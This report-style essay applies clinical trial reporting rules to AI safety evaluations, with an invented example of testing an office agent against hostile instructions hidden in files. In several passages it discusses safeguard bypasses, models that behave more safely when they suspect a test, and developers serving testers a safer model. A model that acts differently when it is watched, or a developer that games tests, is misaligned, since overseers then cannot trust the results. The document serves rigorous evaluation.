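Some details are dangerous to publish. For example, anyone with the code for the harness UK AISI used to attack GPT-5.5's safeguards could have tried to reuse its bypass. For such cases, McCaslin and colleagues recommend that developers leave the details out of the public report, give them to an independent body such as a government safety institute, and publish a statement from that body. OpenAI's list has an exception for security and confidentiality but doesn't require anyone to check what a report withholds. Such a check matters because companies have hidden safety data before. McCaslin and colleagues cite Merck, which obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years before the drug left the market.

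Most of the missing items are not dangerous to publish. An attacker gains almost nothing from learning that a test had a 15-minute limit, or that 20 of its 200 runs crashed. Trade secrets are a more serious concern, since a company may have spent months on its system prompt. Moghadasi and Ghaderi's template accepts a hash of the prompt, a short code computed from the text, instead of the text itself. Readers can then tell whether two runs used the same prompt without reading it. Judging whether the prompt was a good one would still take an outside reviewer with access to the text.

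Good evidence supports the objection that people fill in long checklists carelessly or not at all. In the *WebCONSORT* trial, a checklist tool improved medical articles little, if at all. Reuel and colleagues argue that AI checklists duplicate work teams have already done for their model reports, and that few teams have adopted them. McCaslin and colleagues provide a three-page template and expect a shared standard to save time, because several teams often write one report under a commercial deadline.

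Automatic recording would avoid much of the reporting work. Moghadasi and Ghaderi patched two open-source agents, with about 30 lines of code each, to save a file of settings and results at the end of each run. They found only omissions in the twelve papers, no false statements, and software is good at preventing omissions. It is less good at catching errors: their checking program would accept a temperature of 999, and Arjmandi's automatic cost records counted some tokens twice. Software also can't record why someone excluded a run, so people would still have to write that.

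Voluntary standards have no penalties, but some organisations can enforce them without a new law. Moghadasi and Ghaderi suggest that leaderboard operators collect a settings file with every score and show which fields are complete. Gringras and Salahshoor, who wrote the 13-item checklist VERSIO-AI, want journal editors and reviewers to enforce it. They also want funders to make grants conditional on disclosure and to help researchers get access to better models.

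Experience in medicine suggests that rules achieve little unless someone checks compliance. Journals that endorsed CONSORT still published trials with switched outcomes, and fewer than half of the trials covered by US reporting law posted their results on time. Leaderboards and journals have little influence over the private safety tests that companies run before a release, but the organisations that rely on those tests have more. The Box Commons predicts that evaluation results will be used more in certification, regulation and insurance. An insurer or regulator could refuse to accept a safety score reported without the number of lost runs, the retry rule and the name of the model that answered.

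## Trial reporting rules applied to an AI evaluation

An invented example shows how trial rules could fill the gaps in the proposed standards. A company plans to sell an office agent that reads files and sends messages, and it wants to know how often the agent obeys hostile instructions hidden in those files. It has 1,000 test tasks, each with one such instruction, and a task counts as unsafe if the agent carries out the instruction at any point. The company will release the agent only if fewer than 15% of the tasks are unsafe.

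An outside developer supplies the main model and runs a safety filter. If the filter blocks a request, a second model takes over. If a reply reaches the output limit, the company's harness prompts the model to continue.

The estimand, the amendment rules and the split into two phases build on published proposals. The rules for each harness event, the flow count and the way the documents fit together are this report's own synthesis. Nobody has tested the whole package on a real evaluation.

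### Choosing the question

*Improving the Validity and Practical Usefulness of AI/ML Evaluations* (Binette and Reiter, 2024) adapts the trial guideline on estimands to machine learning. The adapted version has four parts: the population of cases, the way evaluators obtain and handle data, the metric, and the method of combining results. Binette and Reiter want reports to present them prominently rather than in footnotes.

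One example shows why the population of questions matters. On a test of formatting instructions, Llama 2 7B succeeded on 88% of easy questions and 36% of hard ones, while Mistral 7B succeeded on 80% and 45%. Llama leads if more than about 53% of the questions are easy, and Mistral leads otherwise. A single score can't show which model is better unless the report also gives the mix of questions.

None of their examples involves an agent, so retries, continuations and fallbacks don't come up. In trial terms, these are intercurrent events, and the company needs a rule for each. The rules depend on whether it is asking about the whole product or the main model. According to AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, members of the International Network agree that evaluators should test whole systems, but how to do so is still an open question.

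The company writes two estimands. Both use the same 1,000 tasks, the same definition of "unsafe" and one run per task.

| Event | System as served | Main model without fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Retry after a server error that returned no output | Ignore the event | Ignore the event |
| The model refuses | Score the refusal, with no retry | Score the refusal, with no retry |
| Cut-off and automatic continuation | Score the finished task | Score the finished task |
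| The fallback model takes over | Score whatever it does | Treat the main model's outcome as unknown |

In the last row, the first column follows the treatment policy strategy from medicine. The second follows the hypothetical strategy, also from medicine, because it concerns what the main model would have done if the filter had let the request through.

If a run leaves no result because the test machine crashed, the result is missing data, not an intercurrent event, because the crash kept the machine from recording the agent's behaviour but did not change how to interpret that behaviour.

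### Free elicitation, then a frozen run

The team starts without a fixed plan. On 300 practice tasks, it tries different hostile instructions, checks whether the grader recognises harm, and looks for faults in the harness. It records what it tries. AISI has standardised its own elicitation experiments to make them easier to reproduce and compare.

The first estimand concerns the product customers will get, so the team can't rewrite the product's prompts for the test. It can still search for stronger hostile instructions, as an attacker would.

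The team then registers its plan and follows it exactly, running the 1,000 final tasks once. Nobody has used these tasks for practice. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science suggests using 70–80% of tasks for tuning, which would require at least 2,300 practice tasks here. But the Network calls this a rule of thumb and says the absolute number usually matters more than the share, so 300 practice tasks may be enough.

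*PREP-Eval* (Carro, Burnell and colleagues) describes a similar sequence in six phases: goals, design, project plan, data collection, analysis and conclusions. Evaluators register at the end of the third phase, run pilots in the fourth, and document any resulting changes. The company instead runs its pilots before registering, which leaves fewer changes to explain. This reduces credibility only slightly, as long as the practice tasks stay separate.

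Carro and colleagues allow private registration, in which a review board or another outside body sees the plan. These reviewers may ask for changes, which also makes it harder to register a study that is already finished.

Evaluators can even register a plan before the model exists. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) proposes this because p-hacking, or trying analyses until one gives the desired result, often works on one model but not on the next. Evaluators fill in its template with the prompts, the rules for valid outputs and the criteria for choosing a future model, which should be clear enough for an outsider to tell whether a new release qualifies. This approach suits a routine test that a company repeats for each release. It is less suited to a test of one model's full capabilities, because the team needs access to that model during elicitation.

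### The registered protocol

| Item | Entry in the protocol |
|---|---|
| Models | Exact versions of both models; the harness records which one answered each call |
| Harness | Commit hash of the code, digest of the container, text of every prompt |
| Limits | 8,000 output tokens per reply, 100 calls and 30 minutes of working time per task |
| Retries | Up to three after a server error without output; none after a refusal |
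| Continuation | One fixed message after each cut-off, at most twice per task |
| Scoring | A program searches the log of actions; two people check 100 records without knowing which model acted |
| Main result | Unsafe share of the scored tasks, with bounds for lost runs |
| Decision | Release only if the rate stays below 15% when every lost run counts as unsafe |

The second row pins the harness, so any later change to the code, software environment or prompts is detectable. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) explains that evaluators can otherwise mistake a change in the test apparatus for a change in the agent. *FrontierCS 2* (2026), a benchmark of computer science research tasks, names each agent by its model but treats the harness as part of what it measures. It lists each agent's harness, version, reasoning effort and output limit.

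The company can pin its own code this way, but not the developer's model. It can request a particular version of the model and record the version name returned, but neither step proves that the developer served that version unchanged.

### Stopping and amending

The protocol allows the team to stop early only if the agent does something harmful outside the test environment or if more than 5% of the runs are lost, which would suggest a systematic fault.

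The team is not allowed to end the evaluation early just because the unsafe rate looks good. If it tested for significance after every 250 tasks and stopped at the first significant result, its chance of a false positive would rise from 5% to about 13% over the four tests.

Faults in the software will force some changes. In *Patching the Protocol*, Chen, Zhang and Zhang (2026) describe three of their own registered experiments, in which a language model proposed rules and a program checked them. Each experiment needed one repair.

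- The first crashed after completing 37 pairs of cases. The plan was to redraw any unworkable case, but the code did this only for training cases and not for the held-out test cases. The team corrected the code and confirmed that the 37 earlier test cases were workable, so it could keep the data.
- A trial run of the second showed that its budget was impossible. An acceptable proposal had to pay 20 workers at least 3 units each, or 60 in total, from a budget of 50. Without the trial run, the team might have concluded that language models can't design payment schemes.
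- In the third, a bug gave every proposal the same score without causing an error message.

Chen and colleagues record each change in a dated log, leave the old entries unchanged, and state how the change affects existing data. If they have already collected data, they also include a check that readers can rerun. Their evidence is limited to three repairs in one research programme, and they haven't validated their checklist elsewhere. The rules also leave some choices to researchers. For example, the team raised the impossible budget to 100, but other values above 60 would also have worked.

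Under similar rules, the office-assistant team may repair a crash during the run, but it may not change the definition of "unsafe", the main result or the 15% limit. If the team changes what the test measures, it needs a new registration. In Gringras's scaffold experiment, the questions first registered as a sycophancy test turned out to test facts about AI, so Gringras registered an addendum with new sycophancy questions and kept the old ones as a control.

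### Counting all 1,000 tasks

The flow count lists every task that the team registered, with a reason for each loss.

| Stage | Tasks | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Registered and started | 1,000 | |
| Lost: the test machine crashed | 24 | Unknown |
| Lost: server errors continued after three retries | 10 | Unknown |
| Lost: the grader could not read the record | 6 | Unknown |
| Scored | 960 | 90 |
| Scored: main model, clean run | 750 | 75 (10.0%) |
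| Scored: main model, cut off and continued | 60 | 12 (20.0%) |
| Scored: fallback model | 150 | 3 (2.0%) |

A run still counts as clean if it needed a retry that the team must ignore under the protocol. A task belongs in the last row if the fallback model handled any part of it.

The count separates technical failures from the safety result. *When Agents Fail* (2026) similarly records, for coding and office tasks, whether a run ended normally and produced output the grader could accept, separately from whether the answer was correct.

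The same 1,000 tasks give different answers to different questions.

| Question | Unsafe tasks | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| How often is the system unsafe as served? | 90 of 960 | 9.4% |
| How often is the main model unsafe in clean runs? | 75 of 750 | 10.0% |
| How often would the main model be unsafe without the fallback? | 87 to 277 of 1,000 | 8.7% to 27.7% |

The first answer is the relevant one for a customer. It leaves out the 40 lost tasks, but the result is 9.0% if all of them are counted as safe and 13.0% if all are counted as unsafe, so the product meets the company's limit either way.

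The second answer is a per-protocol result. It describes only the tasks that ran smoothly, but customers will also have tasks that don't run smoothly. It is close to the first answer because clean runs make up most of the scored tasks, and because the high unsafe rate in continued runs offsets about half the effect of the low rate in fallback runs.

For the third, the team knows of 87 unsafe outcomes from the main model, 75 in clean runs and 12 in continued ones. It doesn't know what the model would have done on the 150 fallback tasks and the 40 lost ones. The rate could be anywhere from 8.7%, if all 190 would have been safe, to 27.7%, if all would have been unsafe. The company therefore can't tell whether the agent would stay below 15% if an attacker got past the filter.

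The fallback model ran only the tasks that the filter sent to it, and nobody has run the main model on those tasks. The fallback model's 2% unsafe rate therefore doesn't show that it is safer than the main model.

The rule for continuations also affects the rate of unsafe outcomes. Suppose that in 5 of the 60 continued tasks, the agent had already obeyed the hostile instruction before the first cut-off. A product that stopped at the first cut-off would have 83 unsafe outcomes in 960 tasks, or 8.6%.

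Published benchmarks handle lost runs in incompatible ways. *GUI-HARVEST* (2026), which compares harnesses for agents that operate a computer screen, reruns invalid attempts under a policy declared beforehand and used for both harnesses. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) scores runs lost to infrastructure errors as zero. If the office-assistant team recorded zero harm for its lost runs, it would report 9.0%, the lowest rate consistent with its data.

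### The deviation log and the baseline rerun

Gringras published a table for the medical benchmark *IatroBench* that lists each registered choice beside what the study did. For example, the plan had no system prompt, but the study added a generic one. For each deviation, the office-assistant team's log also records the cause, when it was found, and its effect on the main result.

| Registered | As run | Cause | Found | Effect on the 9.4% |
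|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output limit of 8,000 tokens | 4,000 for the first 400 tasks | Old settings file | During the run, before anyone saw scores | 35 tasks cut off too early, 8 of them unsafe; correct limit could give 8.5% to 12.2% |
| Grader reads every action | It missed messages sent from the calendar | Bug in the scoring code | After the first results | Regrading all tasks found 4 more unsafe outcomes and raised the rate from 9.0% |
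| Two people check 100 records | They checked 60 | Lack of time | While writing the report | No change in the rate, but less certainty about the grader |

When a team finds an error matters, because a team that has seen the results could make only the corrections that help it. The grader fix came after the first results, so it deserves more suspicion than the wrong output limit. In its favour, the fix raised the unsafe rate, and the team regraded every task.

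Many deviation lists don't say how each deviation affected the results, even though this is often easy to calculate. Gringras and Salahshoor had planned for an independent reviewer to settle disagreements between two human coders, but instead used a language model directed by one of the coders. They report the resulting share, 52.5%, alongside the 50.2% and 58.6% they would have got by relying on either coder alone, so readers can see how much the change could matter. They provide their register of smaller deviations only on request, so readers can't easily check which deviations they considered small.

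After the main run, the office-assistant team reruns 200 randomly chosen tasks without changing anything. Suppose 16 (8%) switch between safe and unsafe. If 9 get worse and 7 get better, chance could explain the difference. If 14 get worse and 2 get better, chance would produce a split this uneven only 0.4% of the time, and the team should ask whether the developer has changed the model or the service. The Network warns that a provider can serve a model in a degraded state that is hard to detect from overall scores.

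Because 8% of tasks changed outcome in the rerun, two full runs of the same system could differ by about 1.8 points through chance alone. A drop in the unsafe rate from 9.4% to 8.4% after an update would therefore be weak evidence of progress.

With these records, the company can state its main finding briefly:

> The assistant was unsafe on 9.4% of the 960 tasks with a result. The rate is 9.0% if all 40 lost tasks are counted as safe and 13.0% if all are counted as unsafe. A fallback model handled 150 of the 960 tasks. Without it, the rate could be anywhere from 8.7% to 27.7%, because the outcomes of those 150 tasks would also be unknown.

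### Which trial rules carry over

Some AI evaluations are ordinary trials. In an uplift study, researchers randomly assign people to do a task with or without access to a model, then compare how well they do. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) offers 33 guidelines for such studies, and a CONSORT extension adds 14 items for trials of medical AI. The office-assistant test has no human participants, so it resembles a medical trial less closely.

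| Trial rule | Carries over? | Reason or change needed |
|---|---|---|
| Account for every case | Directly | Lost tasks bias a score as lost patients do |
| Log deviations | Directly | Evaluators can often recalculate the effect |
| Hide the treatment from graders | Directly | Software can remove signs of the model and harness |
| Register before collecting data | With changes | Needs proof that nobody had already run the test |
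| Define the estimand | With changes | Needs rules for retries, continuations and fallbacks |
| Amend the protocol | With changes | Needs a check that readers can rerun |
| Analyse every case as assigned | With changes | Needs a statement of which system the result describes |
| Assign cases at random | Seldom needed | The same task can run in every setup |
| Judge by the average effect | Fails for rare, severe harm | Needs worst-case tests as well |
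| Hide the treatment from the subject | Fails if the model recognises the test | Needs more realistic tasks |
| Rely on the sponsor's records | Fails if the developer controls the model and logs | Needs outside access |

**Averages and rare harm.** A trial usually estimates an average effect, but the safety of an AI system can depend on one terrible outcome. Suppose an agent never leaked a customer's whole database in 1,000 runs. The true rate could still be as high as 0.3% (the upper end of a 95% interval), or 3,000 leaks in a million tasks.

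Drug trials have the same weakness. If 200 patients take the new painkiller, the knee trial has only a 2% chance of including at least one case of a side effect that affects 1 patient in 10,000. Regulators therefore keep collecting reports of side effects after they approve a drug. A company can likewise monitor its agent after release, though this helps less if the first failure is a catastrophe.

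A different summary statistic can also help. The Network recommends worst-case statistics for risk assessment, and Bjarnason and colleagues recommend reporting an optimistic and a pessimistic bound from repeated runs. The office-assistant team could run each task 100 times and report the share of tasks with at least one unsafe outcome. If a task has an unsafe outcome in 2% of runs, 100 runs would include at least one 87% of the time.

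This still covers only tasks someone thought to write. Finding worse ones takes an open-ended search by skilled attackers, which no protocol can fully specify.

An evaluator can run the same task with the filter on and off and observe both outcomes. In a clinical trial, a patient who has taken the drug can't go back and take the placebo instead, so the trial can only estimate what would have happened. Many trial methods, including random assignment, exist to get around this problem.

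In the example, suppose the developer agrees to switch off the filter and the team reruns the 190 tasks with unknown outcomes. The main model is unsafe on 45 of the 150 fallback tasks and 6 of the 40 lost ones. Adding the 87 known cases gives 138 unsafe tasks in 1,000, or 13.8%. The range of 19 points shrinks to one estimate with a 95% interval of about 12% to 16%. The interval still includes the 15% limit, but running more tasks would now narrow it.

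Some trial rules are less necessary when a test is easy to rerun, but rules against selective reporting are more necessary, because a team can repeat the test until the result looks good. The protocol should set the number of reruns in advance, and the report should include all of them. The developer may also have changed the model since the first run, and the baseline rerun can help detect this.

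**Models that recognise the test.** If the agent behaves better when it suspects a test, the office-assistant test will underestimate the unsafe rate in ordinary use. Patients in a placebo-controlled trial also know they are being studied, but both groups know it, so the effect largely cancels out when researchers compare them. The office-assistant test has no such comparison, because the company wants to know the unsafe rate itself.

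Suppose the model says it may be in a test in 300 of the 750 clean runs. It is unsafe in 12 of these (4%) and in 63 of the other 450 (14%). The suspicion may have made it more careful, or the tasks in those runs may have contained clumsy hostile instructions that looked like a test and were easy to resist. Excluding the 300 runs wouldn't show which explanation is right, because it would compare different kinds of tasks, much as a per-protocol analysis can compare different kinds of patients. The team would learn more by making those tasks more realistic and running them again.

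The Network asks evaluators to report any awareness of being tested that a model expresses, but notes that a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. Careful reporting can't solve this problem, because even a perfectly documented evaluation may measure only how the model behaves when it recognises that it is being tested.

**Control over the model and the logs.** A drug company pays for its trial, but the clinics see the patients and keep their own records. In the AI example, the developer runs the main model, the filter and the fallback. It could serve the testers a safer version than customers get, and the testers' logs would show only the model name that the developer sent back.

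Registration and flow counts don't stop a developer from supplying a safer version of its model for testing. McCaslin and colleagues cite Volkswagen, which manipulated emissions tests of its diesel cars, as an example of this kind of deception. To check for it, the company running the evaluation could send 200 of the tasks through an ordinary customer account that the developer can't link to the evaluation, then compare the two sets of results. If 8% of tasks change outcome between identical runs, this comparison has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 6 percentage points, so it would catch a much safer test version but not a slightly safer one.

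That check works only after release. An unreleased model has no customer accounts, so outside testers depend on the access and records the developer gives them, unless a regulator can demand more.
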